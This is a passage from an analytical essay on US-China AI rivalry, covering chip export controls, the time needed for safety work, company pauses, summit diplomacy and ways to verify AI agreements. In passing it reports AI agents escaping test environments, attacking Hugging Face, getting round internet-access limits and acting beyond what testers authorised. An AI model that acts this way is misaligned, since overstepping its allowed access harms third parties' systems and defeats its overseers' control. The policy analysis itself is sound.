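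If the safeguards do work, America's lead should grow towards 14 months, though not at once, because Chinese labs would keep what they have already copied. But those labs would also stop depending on new American models, so they would have no reason to slow down when America did. Pausing for six months of safety work would therefore shorten America's lead by the full six months. America would still end up further ahead than if it had left distillation alone (eight months instead of four in the example above), so blocking distillation still makes sense for someone who wants a lead, but they can't consistently also count on China to slow down automatically.

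### How much does safety cost?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the argument about slowing down is mostly unnecessary, because safety rules cost little. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he looked at what Californian, New York and proposed federal bills would require. Companies would have to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

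Alexander estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two non-profits that already did similar work, METR and Apollo Research, which he guessed at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about a thousandth. People who worked at AI labs told him that paperwork, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent in all. He added another 1 percent for the demands likely to come next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards.

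Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a fall from tenfold to 9.8-fold would shorten the lead by three to six days. He contrasts this with IFP's estimate that selling China advanced chips freely could cut America's advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. He therefore finds it strange that people such as Sacks oppose safety rules for fear of China but support selling it chips. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead, because securing a data centre so that an AI can't escape also makes it harder for spies to break into.

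Alexander's arithmetic is persuasive for the bills he discusses, which mostly require companies to gather and report information. It has little bearing on what a company should do after a test goes badly. Running the test may take a few weeks and a few million dollars, but fixing the problem could take any length of time, and a company that can't fix it has to abandon the model or release it anyway. Alexander acknowledges that later rules could be strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and Amodei's proposed speed limits would be rules of that kind.

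In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects it to take "many years" of slower development to make the risk very small. He wasn't answering Alexander, but his estimate is far longer than Alexander's few days. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. He considers America's lead far too short for this, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China refused, he would have America go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

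Amodei's estimate falls between theirs, as he hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Only an estimate in this middle range implies that America needs a longer lead for safety. If Alexander is right about how little time is needed, America's lead is already several times as long as necessary. If Lifland is right, chip controls are unlikely to produce a long enough lead, though they might still help if negotiations failed. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these estimates, because nobody knows what it would take to make a superintelligent system safe.

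It also matters when a country uses its lead to slow down. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, would have been largely wasted. Models then couldn't act on their own or deceive people in any sustained way, and he compares studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. By this reasoning, a month of delay becomes more valuable as models approach the dangerous level, and a country should save its lead until then. But nobody will know exactly when that point has come, and a government that always expects the next month to be more valuable will never use its lead.

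Parrack suggests that a company that worked more steadily might end up no further behind than one that rushed, if it avoided accidents. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. Parrack's suggestion is plausible, but OpenAI's summer is only one case, and a more careful company might have had some of the same accidents.

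### What developers have done with a lead

Anthropic gave up a lead early in its history. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that delay, in November 2022, and the rush that Anthropic might have hoped to avoid began anyway. A single company can't make its competitors wait by giving up its own lead.

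Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a policy that committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies Amodei's argument about countries to a company. The rule is easy to defend, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But it removes the promise to pause in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues expect the least caution. If two companies with the same rule are level, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are.

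The slowdowns later in the year had little to do with anyone's lead. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic slowed some of its own work over the summer. At the start of September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents, so it wasn't clear they were using the time well. Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. The company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within what testers had authorised.

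Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him saying that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

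This is the best evidence so far that a company will use part of a lead for safety. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, though the country as a whole loses less because OpenAI and Google can keep working in the meantime. Anthropic also did this without waiting for the national lead to grow to a year or two, which somewhat weakens the claim that the lead has to come first.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, though he recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of AI research for about an eighth of the time, and a 90-day wait for three quarters of it. According to Global News, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the longer wait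 could slow the company considerably. Amodei said the 14 days might increase over time. But Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its new shareholders may not want it to wait longer than its competitors do.

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but not always. He also thinks that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic makes other companies race harder too. If so, a company's lead can reduce the time available for safety work as well as add to it.

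Only the government can make every American company slow down, and it has shown no wish to. It usually says that America can't stop because China won't, but not all officials think the race is close. A podcast that Brookings (2026) released in June opens with Trump saying, "We are leading China by a lot." In September he turned down Amodei's request for a slowdown. If a president who believes that America is far ahead won't give up even a few weeks of its lead, another six months' lead probably wouldn't change his mind. The companies' own pauses suggest that a frightening accident might change it.

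## Does hindering a rival rule out working with it?

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI diplomacy with China until the spring of 2026. Then Anthropic built Mythos, which could break into computer systems, and alarmed officials began to explore an emergency channel with Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Six months later, Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

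Chip controls aren't necessary if the two countries could remove the danger by agreement. If the controls make a good agreement impossible, that may be the greatest harm they do, greater than lost sales or delayed medicines.

### A stag hunt, with and without chip controls

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter gains nothing by leaving while the others stay, but one who expects the others to leave should go after a rabbit. For America and China, Babic and Wong think the stag represents both avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating, and gaining from developing AI commercially together.

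The payoffs here are invented to illustrate the idea. Each country gets 4 if both cooperate. It gets 3 if it goes alone, whatever the other does, and 0 if it cooperates and the other doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the other country will cooperate, cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, which is at least as much as going alone only if *p* is 75 percent or more. Two governments that would both prefer an agreement can fail to reach one because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

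Babic and Wong give a weak reason for choosing this game. They point out that many people can use the same AI model at once and that its owner can shut people out. But whether a situation is a stag hunt depends on how much each side would gain by deserting. If America would get 5 by building powerful AI while China held back, it would desert even a partner it fully trusted. Babic and Wong don't discuss a decisive military advantage, the prize supporters of the controls have in mind.

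Those supporters can use the same game to argue that hindering helps. Suppose chip controls cut what Beijing gets by going alone from 3 to 1, and Washington promises to lift them if Beijing cooperates. Beijing then needs to be only 25 percent confident that Washington will do its part. But the controls may also raise what Washington gets by going alone, say from 3 to 3.5, and Washington then needs to be 87.5 percent confident in Beijing. In that case the controls have made Beijing more willing to cooperate and Washington less willing. If going alone became worth more than 4 to Washington, it wouldn't cooperate at all.

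This leverage comes entirely from the promise to lift the controls. Suppose Washington keeps them whatever Beijing does, lowering Beijing's payoff by 2 and raising its own by 0.5 in every outcome. Beijing can't avoid the loss by cooperating, so the loss gives it no reason to cooperate. Both countries then need 75 percent confidence again.

| Chip controls | Confidence Beijing needs | Confidence Washington needs |
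|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Lifted if Beijing cooperates | 25% | 87.5% |
| Kept whatever Beijing does | 75% | 75% |

Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, which puts him in the last row. On these numbers, his controls would neither help nor hurt the negotiations, though Washington could still bargain with something else, such as a promise not to tighten the controls further. The numbers also don't account for resentment and fear, which could make Beijing value an agreement less or trust Washington less.

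### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi approved talks on the dangers of AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks began in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

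The controls clearly hindered the Geneva talks, but they may not have been the main obstacle. Sullivan also said that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match humans at everything. If he was right, they would have had little to say about losing control of such AI even if Washington had not restricted chip sales.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. American controls on chip exports to China were then two years old, and the United States widened them about two weeks later. So the controls didn't prevent this agreement. But the promise was easy to make, because neither government wants a machine to be able to launch its missiles.

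The talks then lapsed for more than a year. Sullivan said he had urged Trump's team to continue them and found it uninterested. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of CSIS said that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks because they thought the winner of the race would take everything. On this account, Washington's wish to win caused the delay, not Beijing's anger about chips. But that wish is also one reason for denying China chips, so a government that holds this view will probably be bad at diplomacy whatever its export rules are.

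Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Washington had relaxed its rules on the H200 that January, which may have improved the mood, but the officials who spoke to the newspaper gave Mythos as the reason. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May and September summits together led to an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

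The chip shortage could have helped indirectly. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The heads of China's top labs had been complaining for months about their lack of computing power, and some said they might never catch up. A government that expects to stay behind has more reason to want the leader to be careful. These remarks are the best evidence in the record for the leverage argument, although Remler was describing engineers, not the officials who decide on talks.

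In September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that Washington says "super intelligence" where Beijing says AI. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

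Washington immediately set a limit on this cooperation. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A joint slowdown by the two countries would require the dialogue to move in that direction.

The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place within the countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, who chaired it, also bargain over tariffs. Having the same officials handle both subjects makes it easier to trade chips for safety commitments, but it also means a quarrel over chips or soybeans could stop the safety talks.

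### The week of the remote-access rule

The most direct test so far came in November 2026. Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad on 16 November, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

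The meeting went well. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he hadn't done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, complained about the rule but left room for talks, telling Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over it to prevent further deterioration (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

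The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a new understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions on its own. He added that competition over AI wouldn't affect this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that American labs must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

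It isn't clear how much Xi agreed to. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but doesn't mention weapons or armies. He may have agreed to more in private, but a promise that only one side describes is a poor basis for trust between two armed forces.

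Diplomacy also seems to have restrained the controls. Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip to China, and told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." This ought to worry people who want strict controls, though it may reassure those who want the controls to be negotiable.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, Washington warned American companies that new Chinese regulations could let Beijing seize their assets for obeying American export controls, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. Both governments still kept to their plan for a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi that year, in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

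### Did the controls give Washington leverage?

In this record, Beijing never walked away from AI talks because of chips. Washington never made a clear offer to lift the controls, so it obtained nothing that way. The record resembles the last row of the table, in which the controls and the talks continue side by side and hardly affect each other.

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union for four decades. In that time Washington and Moscow still set up a hotline, limited their missiles and, in 1987, agreed to scrap a whole class of them. But those treaties limited missiles rather than the goods the West was withholding. An AI treaty would probably limit the use of advanced chips, which America is already withholding from China, so China would have more reason to suspect that the treaty was meant to make its shortage permanent.

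China has also broken off security talks over other grievances. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear weapons because America was selling arms to Taiwan. A year earlier it had refused a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers while its own minister was under American sanctions. So China may not stay patient about chips, especially if Congress passes the three bills that Beijing denounced in July.

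A threat may give more leverage than a restriction already in force, but a rival that gives in under pressure can take back the concession once the pressure has gone. In 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking when Xi promised Barack Obama that China's government wouldn't steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but American officials later accused Beijing of breaking the promise. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now thinks its cybersecurity negotiations with China put American companies at a disadvantage.

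Export controls also lose their bargaining value over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips won't be a permanent chokepoint, and criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating them as a prize to restrict or bargain with. If China made its own advanced chips, it would have no reason to trade anything for Nvidia's. If Washington means to use the controls in a bargain, it should do so before then.

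Trump has made it harder to trade chips for inspections. In the week of the Shenzhen summit he suggested that America might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Beijing can get the chips by waiting, it needn't offer anything for them. Congress may also limit what America can offer. For 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would prevent the president from lifting the ban, so he couldn't offer to do so in return for inspections.

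### Research that no longer happens

Scientists cooperate as well as governments. For years Chinese and American scientists wrote more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. Stanford University's AI Index of 2023 reported that the number of these joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest growth in the series. This slowdown came before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have started it. Possible causes include the pandemic, which stopped most travel, and American investigations of scientists with ties to China.

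*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang, 2024) examined American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating foreign ties in 2018. It compared scientists who had previously published with colleagues in China to those who had published with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially in fields that depended heavily on NIH funding or Chinese collaborators. The comparison is useful because both groups had foreign partners and lived through the pandemic. But the study covers only the life sciences, and computer scientists may have reacted differently.

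Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021 to 2022. Seventy-two percent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. Data on where scientists worked suggest that fear led some scientists to leave. In 2021, more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent who had trained in America gave up an American post for a Chinese one, 22 percent more than in 2020. Some of them would have moved anyway, for better pay or to be near their parents.

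These losses are serious, and they also hurt Americans who want to keep a lead, because they send skilled people to the rival. But they come from investigating people, and a government can stop doing that while still blocking chip sales. Someone could consistently support chip controls and want to welcome Chinese students.

In practice, measures that hinder a rival tend to come with limits on cooperation. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out technologies such as AI. Visa rules affect meetings as well as jobs. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. Researchers there could present their work but couldn't meet in person with those attending in San Diego.

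### Could anyone check?

David Sacks objects that America couldn't tell whether China was keeping an agreement on AI. Unlike a missile silo, which is visible from space, a training run is a computation inside an ordinary-looking building. If he is right, cooperation on the most important matters is impossible, whatever Washington does about chips.

The usual reply is that the computation may be invisible but the chips aren't. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could use them:

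1. Governments track who buys advanced chips, so that nobody can secretly gather enough for a large training run.
2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained each model.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, rerun small parts of the training, and check that the results match the developer's record.

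A developer who had secretly trained a forbidden model would have fingerprints that matched nothing in its records. Inspectors could discover this without taking a copy of the model. Otherwise neither country would accept the inspections, because they would give away its best work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six separate layers of verification, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. So Sacks is probably right about an agreement signed next month, but too pessimistic about one signed in a few years if somebody funds the work now.

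An agreement not to build the very largest data centres is much easier to check than an agreement not to train any model above a certain ability. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with a million of them would need 1.4 gigawatts. That is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, and the site would be easy to spot in satellite images. But 20,000 of these chips could train a model like GPT-5, and they would need only about 28 megawatts, which isn't unusual for an industrial building. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, 5,000 chips and 7 megawatts would be enough to train an equally capable model a year later.

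Chip controls could both help and hinder inspectors. They leave China with fewer chips to count, and the location tracking that Congress is considering could help inspectors later. But controls also encourage smuggling, and inspectors would have to find the smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, there were enough of these by the end of 2025 for more than 30 such training runs at once. Controls also push Chinese labs towards Huawei's chips, whose design Washington can't influence. Beijing is unlikely to accept American-made monitoring devices, since it was suspicious even of the H20. Engineers from both countries would have to be able to take the devices apart.

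The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer to press a button looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Both governments may still keep the promise as long as each fears its own machines could start a war. The promise will be weakest in a crisis, when waiting for a human decision may mean losing to a faster opponent.

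### What rivals can do without much trust

Some cooperation needs little verification because each side benefits from doing its own part. Suppose an American company's agents escaped during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, but this time broke into the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. If the American government quickly told them it was an accident, they might not retaliate, and the American government would risk little more than embarrassment. Chinese officials would have to believe the warning, though, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

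The new incident channel may eventually do this. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would be serious enough to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These gaps matter because Beijing hasn't always taken Washington's calls. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Officials could agree in advance on a few examples of reportable incidents and practise the calls, without either country having to reveal how its models work.

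Sharing safety methods is a little riskier. If an American lab finds a way to stop AI agents from leaving a test environment, it benefits when Chinese labs use it too, because an escaped Chinese agent could do as much damage in Chicago as an American one. But a good test of whether a model can hack a power station also shows people how to do it. The two countries could start by sharing methods for containing models and keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves. The American government is probably not ready even for this, given how reluctant it has been to let Britain test new American models.

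Contact between researchers has survived four years of chip controls. Since 2023, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Neither government has to obey them, but when officials want an agreement, they will need people in both countries who have already worked out what it might contain.

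Other governments can cooperate with China while denying it technology. The Netherlands keeps ASML's best chipmaking machines out of China, yet in November 2026 its foreign minister signed a joint statement in Beijing that called for international rules on military AI and further talks about export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. This is easier for the Dutch than for Washington because nobody in Beijing suspects them of wanting to dominate the world with AI. Washington could reduce that suspicion by accepting in America any inspection it wanted in China.
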